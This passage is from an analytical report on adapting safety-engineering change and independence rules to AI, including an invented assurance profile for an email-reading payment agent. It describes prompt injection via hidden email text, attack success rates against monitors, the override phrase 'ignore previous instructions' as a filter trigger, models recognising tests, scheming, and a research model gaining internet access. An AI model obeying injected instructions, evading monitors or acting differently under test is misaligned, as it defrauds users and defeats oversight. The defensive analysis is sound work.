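According to the draft, even small changes to an AI system may bring risks that are "unknowable ahead of time", and it may be impossible to predict the effect of changing a model without making the change and testing the result. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier support this view.

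The instructions that follow are mostly about keeping records. Organisations should put hardware, software, settings and training data under version control, and review and log changes to models used for cyber defence. Under Secure, managing configuration has priority 1 and assessing changes has priority 2. A company that did all this would know exactly which model it tested in March and which it is running in June, but it would have no rule for deciding which of the March test results still apply.

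Two passages come closer to such a rule, but both are in the Defend column, which covers AI that protects other systems. One advises adversarial tests and "evaluation gates" that block deployment if safety or quality drops. The other advises organisations recovering from an attack to confirm that a restored model performs as expected before declaring operations back to normal. Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more than restoring last month's copy would, so it should get at least the same check.

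### Overlays on NIST's control catalogue

NIST is also writing a series of control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts the controls in SP 800-53 to a particular kind of system. According to the draft profile, the series will cover generative AI, predictive AI and its fine-tuning, and AI agents working alone or in groups.

The catalogue already contains much of what the profile lacks, and it scales these duties with the possible harm. US agencies rate each information system low, moderate or high according to the damage that a breach could do. NIST's control baselines then set the minimum for each rating:

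| Duty | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the security impact of a change before making it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After a change, verify the affected controls again | No | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse the change in a separate test environment first | No | No | Yes |
| Use independent assessors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have independent testers try to break in | No | No | Yes |

An independent assessor may work inside or outside the organisation, but must not assess their own work or have a conflict of interest involving the system. This rule is coarser than ISO 26262's I0 to I3 scale but follows the same principle.

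The draft profile cites the basic controls for change analysis, assessment and penetration testing, but not the separate additions to those controls in the last four rows of the table. A company that looked up only the cited controls would analyse its changes in advance but might never verify anything afterwards. For AI, the later verification matters more, because NIST itself says that analysis in advance may not work. The separate test environment is the most useful item in the table for a language model, since a team can make a change there and see what it does before deciding whether to release it. NIST's baselines require a separate test environment only for high-impact systems, so the overlays would have to extend that requirement to other systems.

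### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's standard, dated December 2025, is based on a British government code of practice. It sets out 13 principles, covering design through to the disposal of data and models. It assigns duties to particular parties, mainly the developers who build a model and the operators who deploy it. NIST's profile addresses the organisation as a whole.

ETSI is more specific than NIST's draft on two of the three duties. On independence, it recommends that developers and operators use independent security testers with skills relevant to AI. On change, it tells developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat security testing and evaluation. It also calls for renewed threat modelling, a structured search for possible attacks, when a new setting creates a security risk.

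The rule that major updates count as new avoids the hardest part of change impact analysis, which is working out which old test results are still valid. But someone still has to decide which updates are major, and a developer facing a costly round of tests has a reason to call an update minor. Many teams would have considered the insecure-code fine-tuning described earlier to be minor. In aviation, the authority must accept the classification, but a voluntary standard has no authority behind it to do that.

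ETSI's treatment of traceability is closer to NIST's. ETSI asks developers to keep an audit trail covering the system's design, the sources of training data and changes to system prompts. An auditor could use it to reconstruct how a model was developed, but would need another record to find which test covers a particular threat.

### Security beside the safety standards

Older industries cover attacks in standards separate from their safety standards. Industrial plants covered by IEC 61508 usually use IEC 62443 for this. Like IEC 61508, it has four levels, but they describe the attacker. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and Level 4 against a skilled and highly motivated group with extensive resources. A SIL cannot express this difference because it is based on failure rates, and a relay's failure rate does not depend on the attacker's skill.

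Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, alongside ISO 26262. Analysts following the standard rate how badly an attack could affect safety, finances, the vehicle's operation or people's privacy, and how feasible the attack is, then combine the two ratings into a risk value. The team then argues in a cybersecurity case, modelled on the safety case, that it has dealt with the risks.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, as under ISO 26262, a team that wants to reuse a component must analyse it again if it plans to modify the component or put it in a new environment. ISO/SAE 21434 also requires a new analysis when the component and its environment are unchanged but relevant information about the component has changed, for example because researchers have discovered a new kind of attack. The safety standards have little need for this rule, since a new paper does not invalidate the wheel-speed filter's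 test results. The rule matters more for a language model, which can quickly lose its resistance to prompt injection when a new attack is published, even if its weights are unchanged.

DO-326A, aviation's security process standard, did not fit established change analysis when AIA reviewed it in 2022. The mismatch had become urgent because, from January 2021, the European regulator EASA included cybersecurity in its certification requirements for aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, and companies had to consider security when changing any certified aircraft, however old its design.

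The AIA working group gave its proposals to the joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee, which agreed to write a Revision B and planned to complete it in 2024. The revision was meant to let a company start from the change, find out how far its security effects reach, classify it and do work in proportion to its size. It was also meant to work for aircraft with no earlier security analysis. AIA had expected the FAA to propose US rules in May 2023, but the FAA published its proposal in August 2024. Meanwhile, the agency imposed similar requirements on individual designs through special conditions.

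A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is in much the same position as the owner of an old aircraft, because it often has no record of which attacks the original developer tested. If its procedure starts from how serious a successful attack on the whole product would be, the first small change will require a full security assessment. That may be right for a change to the model itself, but it would be excessive for a change to the page that displays the answers.

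### Outside review and release stages at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models go beyond this guidance in some respects, largely under rules they write themselves. They also address the risk that the model itself will act against its operators' wishes, which ordinary security standards do not cover.

On 20 October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it based that judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

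METR also saw examples that the public version leaves out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reviewer can meet IEC 61508's independence requirement for SIL 4 and still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows it only selected records.

METR's reasoning also determines how long its conclusion lasts. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that reason no longer holds for a more capable successor. Under a change impact analysis, METR would need to renew its agreement with each significant gain in capability, even if Anthropic kept all its safeguards the same.

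OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a required review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release. These resemble the FAA's staged reviews, and the company has also adopted safety cases. The first review is valuable because a model can cause trouble long before release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

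Government guidance for that early period is only beginning. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to write voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their assigned task during training or evaluation. NIST also plans to look at how companies should log events in a model's life cycle and preserve evidence about them. It has set no deadlines for this work.

Reviews of either kind depend on employees being able to speak openly to the reviewers, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they can. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking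 out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not settle who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, particularly details of weaknesses an attacker could use. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will tell it less. Boeing's certification staff faced a similar deterrent in dealing with the FAA. A company and its evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, which records the evaluator will see and which employees may discuss them without asking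 permission.

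## A worked security profile for an AI system

The profile below specifies which test results a company may still rely on after changing an AI system. Neither NIST's draft nor ETSI's standard specifies this. The company and its test results are invented.

An engineering firm with 400 staff uses a language-model agent to read its accounts mailbox, match invoices to orders and request payments to suppliers. The firm rents the model from an outside provider. The agent can only request payments, and a conventional program, the payment service, checks each request and sends the money. A second language model, the monitor, reads the email alongside the agent's request and holds suspicious payments for a person to review.

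The closest published counterpart is *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which works through a hypothetical customer service agent that issues refunds. Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method, and the profile here is also untested.

### How much harm a compromise could do

The profile assigns a system a class from 1 to 4, based on the worst thing an attacker could do with it. Class 1 is a nuisance, and class 2 is a loss the company can absorb or reverse. Class 3 could ruin the company or do lasting harm to many people. Class 4 could kill people or cause damage far beyond the company. As in ISO 26262, the analysts ignore the system's own safeguards when they choose the class.

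The firm keeps $3 million in the account the agent pays from and could not survive losing it. An attacker who controlled an agent without safeguards could empty the account in minutes, so the agent is class 3.

Criminals already target such payments. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a vendor's article, cites a finding that 76% of US organisations experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes a simulated attack in which the security company Barracuda took over an email account, used its AI assistant to find a pending transfer of $247,500, and redirected the money. The attacker in that simulation already controlled an account, but emails with hidden instructions are also in circulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that Barracuda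 described an invoice email containing hidden instructions for an AI assistant to add an urgent task that changed a supplier's payment details.

The grade applies to the whole system, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a Forcepoint researcher who considers an AI low-risk if it can only summarise web pages, but a high-impact target if it can process payments.

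The scale leaves out ISO 26262's exposure rating because an attacker can create a rare situation on purpose and repeat it, whereas drivers meet one only by chance.

### From threat to test result

| Threat | Security requirement | Control | Test | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email directs a payment to a criminal | SR-1: pay only accounts on the approved supplier list | Payment service rejects other accounts | 40 requests with unlisted, mistyped or blank account numbers | All 40 rejected | B7 |
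| Many small thefts pass the limit on single payments | SR-2: pay at most $25,000 a day without a person's approval | Payment service keeps a daily total | 30 bursts of small requests | All 30 stopped at the limit | B6 |
| A forged email changes a supplier's bank details | SR-3: change details only after phoning the supplier on a number already on file | Staff make the call; the agent cannot edit the list | 20 forged requests sent to staff | 18 refused, **2 accepted** | B7 |
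| Hidden text persuades the agent to pay a false invoice | SR-4: hold any payment prompted by hidden instructions | Monitor | 299 scenarios, with up to 150 attacks on each | Attacker succeeded in 6 | B7 |
| Hidden text makes the agent leak confidential email | SR-5: tell suppliers only the status of their own invoices | Replies use fixed templates | **missing** | – | – |
| – | **none** | Filter deletes emails containing "ignore previous instructions" | – | – | – |

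B7, the firm's seventh baseline, consists of version 4.2 of the model, system prompt 31, the payment service and its permissions, the supplier list of 2 March, and version 1.6 of the monitor. B6 differed only in using system prompt 30. The payment service never reads the system prompt, so an auditor can accept the B6 result for SR-2 after confirming that the service's files have not changed.

The tests for SR-1 and SR-2 send requests straight to the payment service, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent. The service is ordinary software, so the team can trace its code to requirements and measure structural coverage. It doesn't read the emails, so their wording cannot change how it applies its checks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports enforcing these requirements in ordinary software. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence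 configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Srivastava's invented agent also has a check outside the model. Planted notes still cause the model to request excessive refunds, but the check, which runs on the server, blocks all 60 forced attempts.

SR-2 deals with thefts that a limit on single payments would miss. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports on scam sites that asked AI agents for payments of $1 to $5. A director at the security company Zscaler suspects the criminals chose these amounts to stay within agents' spending limits. Of 26 models that Zscaler tested, four paid. At $5 each, 5,000 thefts would be needed to reach the firm's daily limit.

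No simple rule in code can recognise a false invoice, so SR-4 depends on a model. The attacker succeeded in 2% of the scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample, the team can be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed in fewer than 4% of similar ones. The firm set a 5% limit before the test, so the result passes. Srivastava also requires the team to set the limit first and compare it with the upper bound. A test with no failures in 25 attempts does not meet a 10% limit, because the true rate could still be as high as 13.7%.

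SR-3 fails. Barracuda recommends human approval for changes to suppliers' details, but in its simulation the finance team changed the details because the request came from the chief executive's real mailbox. Srivastava gives credit for human oversight only after someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The firm could require a second employee to make the call, then repeat the test with new forgeries.

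SR-5 has a control but no test. Until someone has tested the templates, the firm could remove the threat by switching off the agent's replies. Letting the agent handle only 5% of the mail would reduce the number of possible leaks but leave the route open.

Like the brake pulse, the filter in the last row has no requirement behind it. Forcepoint found the filter's trigger phrase in real attacks, but the filter would also delete a bank's warning that quoted the phrase, and no requirement specifies how it should handle such a message. It also needs permission to delete company mail, which an attacker might exploit. The team should write a requirement and test the filter against it, or remove the filter.

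### Who checks, and who can stop release

| Step | Checker | Who pays | Who sees the raw results | Who can stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another engineer on the team | Product team | Product team | Product manager |
| 2 | Security team under a different manager | Security department | Security team and its head | Head of security |
| 3 | Internal audit | The board, from a separate budget | Internal audit and the board | The board's audit committee |
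| 4 | Outside organisation | The firm's fraud insurer | The outside organisation, the insurer and the board | The board, or the insurer by refusing cover |

The minimum step equals the system's class, so internal audit must repeat or witness the tests of this agent. Another engineer is enough for routine code reviews. Whatever the class, its assignment needs a check at step 3 or above, as with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. A firm without an internal audit department would have to hire an outsider.

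The insurer pays at step 4 because it bears part of the loss if the checker is too lenient. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may rubber-stamp the results. They note that other industries treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. They consider payment by insurers promising but recommend no particular model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the companies building the most capable models would pay into.

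The profile gives the checker the raw results because a summary can leave out the failures. Access and publication are contentious at the big AI companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but was not seeking to approve whole reports. In the profile, the firm may correct factual errors in a draft and redact secrets, but the checker may disclose that the firm has done so.

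AI checkers need a separate rule because models often make the same mistakes. If the checking model comes from the same developer as the agent's model, or from the same base weights, the firm acts on any problems the checker finds but does not count a clean result as evidence. A model from another family can count as step 1 once the team has measured how often both models miss the same planted attacks.

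Suppose hidden instructions fool the agent 10% of the time and the monitor misses 20% of attacks. If the agent's and monitor's errors are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. If the monitor misses every attack that fools the agent, 10% do. Srivastava uses the higher figure unless a test has shown that the errors are independent.

### What a change does to the evidence

In the table below, "rerun" again means repeating the old test, and "void" means that the team must replace the item.

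| Trigger | Keep | Rerun | Void |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights from the provider | Payment service tests; staff test | All attack tests; monitor tests | The monitor's record of normal behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on the firm's invoices | Payment service tests; staff test | All attack tests; tests of unrelated behaviour | The provider's test results for the original model; the monitor's record of normal behaviour |
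| System prompt | Payment service tests; staff test | All attack tests; monitor tests | The review of the old prompt |
| New tool or permission | Tests of controls that the new tool cannot bypass | All attack tests | The class and the list of threats |
| New source of retrieved data | Payment service tests; staff test | Attack tests, with attacks planted in the new source | The analysis of who can put text in front of the agent |
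| New monitoring model | Payment service tests; attack tests of the agent alone | Attack tests of the agent and monitor together | The monitor's measured miss rate and its alarm settings |
| Newly published attack | Results for controls the attack cannot affect | Attack tests, with the new attack added | Any claim to resist that kind of attack |

The evidence for the payment service remains valid in most rows because the changes happen outside it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes updates that preserve a component's interface, which may need only local checks, from changes to a boundary between components, which may invalidate several claims about the system. Letting the agent edit the supplier list would change such a boundary. The payment service would still reject unlisted accounts, but an attacker could get the agent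 to add an account to the list.

The system prompt row is stricter than Srivastava's approach, which keeps all the refund agent's evidence after a small prompt edit. In the experiment described earlier, one word in a prompt made one model reject nearly everything, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Srivastava also acknowledges that the method does not account for many small changes adding up.

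A provider can also change the model without the firm doing anything. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list such updates among the reasons traditional safety cases do not fit AI. *Recursive Governance* (2026) explains that after a model change, a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with a record of normal runs may produce false alarms or a false sense of coverage. The paper therefore calls for suspending the agent until it passes validation again, and allows no waiver for the two highest-risk tiers. The engineering firm would need staff who can pay invoices by hand in the meantime. It would also benefit from a contract that keeps the old version available while it tests the new one.

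### Evidence that expires while the product stays the same

The newly published attack is the only trigger in the table that involves no change to the system or its data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, notes that a claim about a deployed system can stop being valid without an obvious failure, and lists newly discovered hazards as one cause.

Better attackers have the same effect. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tested seven models against teams of AI agents in 100 scenarios, changing the model that powered the attackers but not the defenders. With up to 150 attempts allowed, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of the scenarios when the attackers used Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 31% when they used the more capable Gemini 4 Argon. The same change of attacker lowered Gemini 4 Argon's own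 resistance from 100% to 87%, and it fell to 66% when the attackers could make up to 320 attempts. The tests excluded protections outside the Gemini models and used harmless actions as the attackers' goals, so these figures do not measure the risk to a finished product.

A firm that tested its agent in March with the best attacker then available could therefore hold a certificate that was accurate when issued but badly out of date by autumn. Under the profile, attack results expire after 90 days, or sooner if a much stronger attacking model appears. The 90-day limit is a judgment, as are the review periods Srivastava suggests. The firm's permission to run the agent cannot extend past the earliest expiry date among the results it depends on, a rule taken from *R-BED*.

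The SR-1 result needs no such date, because the check does not depend on wording and better wording would not help against it. A newly discovered flaw in the payment service's own code would void the result, as with any other software.

### Objections to borrowing from safety engineering

Researchers disagree about how well safety engineering transfers to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want AI developers to adopt more of it. They argue that developers have borrowed the safety case but often use it only to justify a finished model, and that it should shape decisions from the start of development. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites aviation software as an example of how documentation and outside validation can make complex systems safer, though it notes disagreement over how closely AI rules should follow such analogies.

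Ryan Greenblatt is more sceptical in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, doubting that any company could secure extremely capable AI against the most powerful states within four years. Greenblatt also expects it to be hard to rule out that such a system is scheming, or secretly working against its operators. An accounts agent with a spending limit is a much easier case, but it still faces several serious objections.

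#### Nobody can fully specify the behaviour

Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it. No list of requirements could cover everything the accounts agent might write.

But the firm can specify which outcomes the agent must never cause. "Pay only accounts on the approved list" is precise enough to test, whatever email prompted the request. Such rules work for payments because a program can check an account number and a total. They work less well for confidential information, which is hard to define, so SR-5 restricts replies to fixed templates instead of relying on the agent to judge what is confidential. An agent that wrote free-form advice to customers would not have this protection.

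#### Attackers adapt, so failure rates mean little

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against two defences that relied on prompts rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to more than 95% with adapted ones.

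This objection is correct about failure rates. The team's 2% is not the chance that the next malicious email will work, because an attacker who finds one that works can send it again. The team can still use the figure to compare versions if it records the attacker's strength and number of attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends routinely testing each defence with attacks adapted to it. In its three-stage test, one defence showed notable weakness only in the third stage, when the attacker adapted to it.

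The firm should also plan for the model to fail. If an attacker defeats both the agent and the monitor, SR-1 still limits payments to known suppliers and SR-2 caps the day's loss at $25,000, unless someone has tricked the staff into approving more or changing a supplier's account. The failed staff test is therefore more urgent than the monitor's miss rate.

#### Weekly updates make repeated testing too expensive

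The attack test consists of up to 44,850 attempts. If each costs 5 cents, a full run costs about $2,200, and running it for every weekly update costs about $117,000 a year. Combining the updates into one monthly release would reduce this to about $27,000. The firm could also agree in advance which changes it will make and which tests they must pass, as US makers of AI medical devices can.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a way to narrow the testing. Before training an update, the operator declares which inputs it should affect. A statistical test then bounds how often the new model's decisions differ from the old model's on all other inputs. Changes outside the declared area count against the update even if they are improvements. For example, the firm could show that an update for reading Spanish invoices had barely changed decisions on English ones. But the guarantee applies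 to a particular distribution of traffic, and an attacker will look for inputs that rarely occur in it. The firm could therefore do less routine accuracy testing, but it would still have to run the attack tests.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, perhaps checking a company's governance yearly, the model at each release, and its configuration continuously. If a company cannot retest a class 3 agent every week, it should update the agent less often.

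#### Models may recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping test material private, forbidding developers to train on it, and adding marked text that can later reveal whether they trained on it. They also want auditors to confirm that the system under test matches the one in use. Since the engineering firm rents its model, its contract should bar the provider from keeping the test emails. The firm can also plant forged invoices in the live mailbox that list a bank account the firm controls.

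Even with these measures, the model may still be able to tell a test from real use. The profile therefore counts failing an attack test as strong evidence of a weakness, and passing one as weaker evidence of safety. The payment service's tests do not have this problem, because the service cannot recognise a test.

#### Paperwork can displace thought

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* collects views on both sides, including the objection that writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects" because it encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues attribute this criticism to Greenblatt and partly agree. Safety engineers call the problem "paper safety", when a document only confirms a decision already made. Their answer is to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

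A trace matrix is less prone to this than an essay, but people can still fill in its cells without thinking. The poor trace records that medical device makers sent to their regulator suggest that some do. The firm could ask its checkers to write the strongest case against release, and it could record how often their work leads to changes in the agent. If a year of checks leads to no changes, the board should ask an outsider to attack the system before it trusts the records.

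### Which parts carry over

The trace matrix, the baseline and the separation between maker and checker apply unchanged, because they concern records and people. The rules for conventional code also still apply to the payment service. A company therefore has a reason to put its most important limits in that service, where the older methods still work.

Change impact analysis needs the most changes, because the firm must rerun every attack test whenever the model or its prompt changes. Security results also need an expiry date and a description of the attacker. The independence requirements need the added rule about model families, because the safety standards' independence scales cover only people and their organisations.

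Structural coverage of the model and numerical failure targets such as those of IEC 61508 do not work here, for the reasons given earlier. Proven-in-use arguments do not work either, because a million payments without a theft might mean only that no capable attacker had tried.
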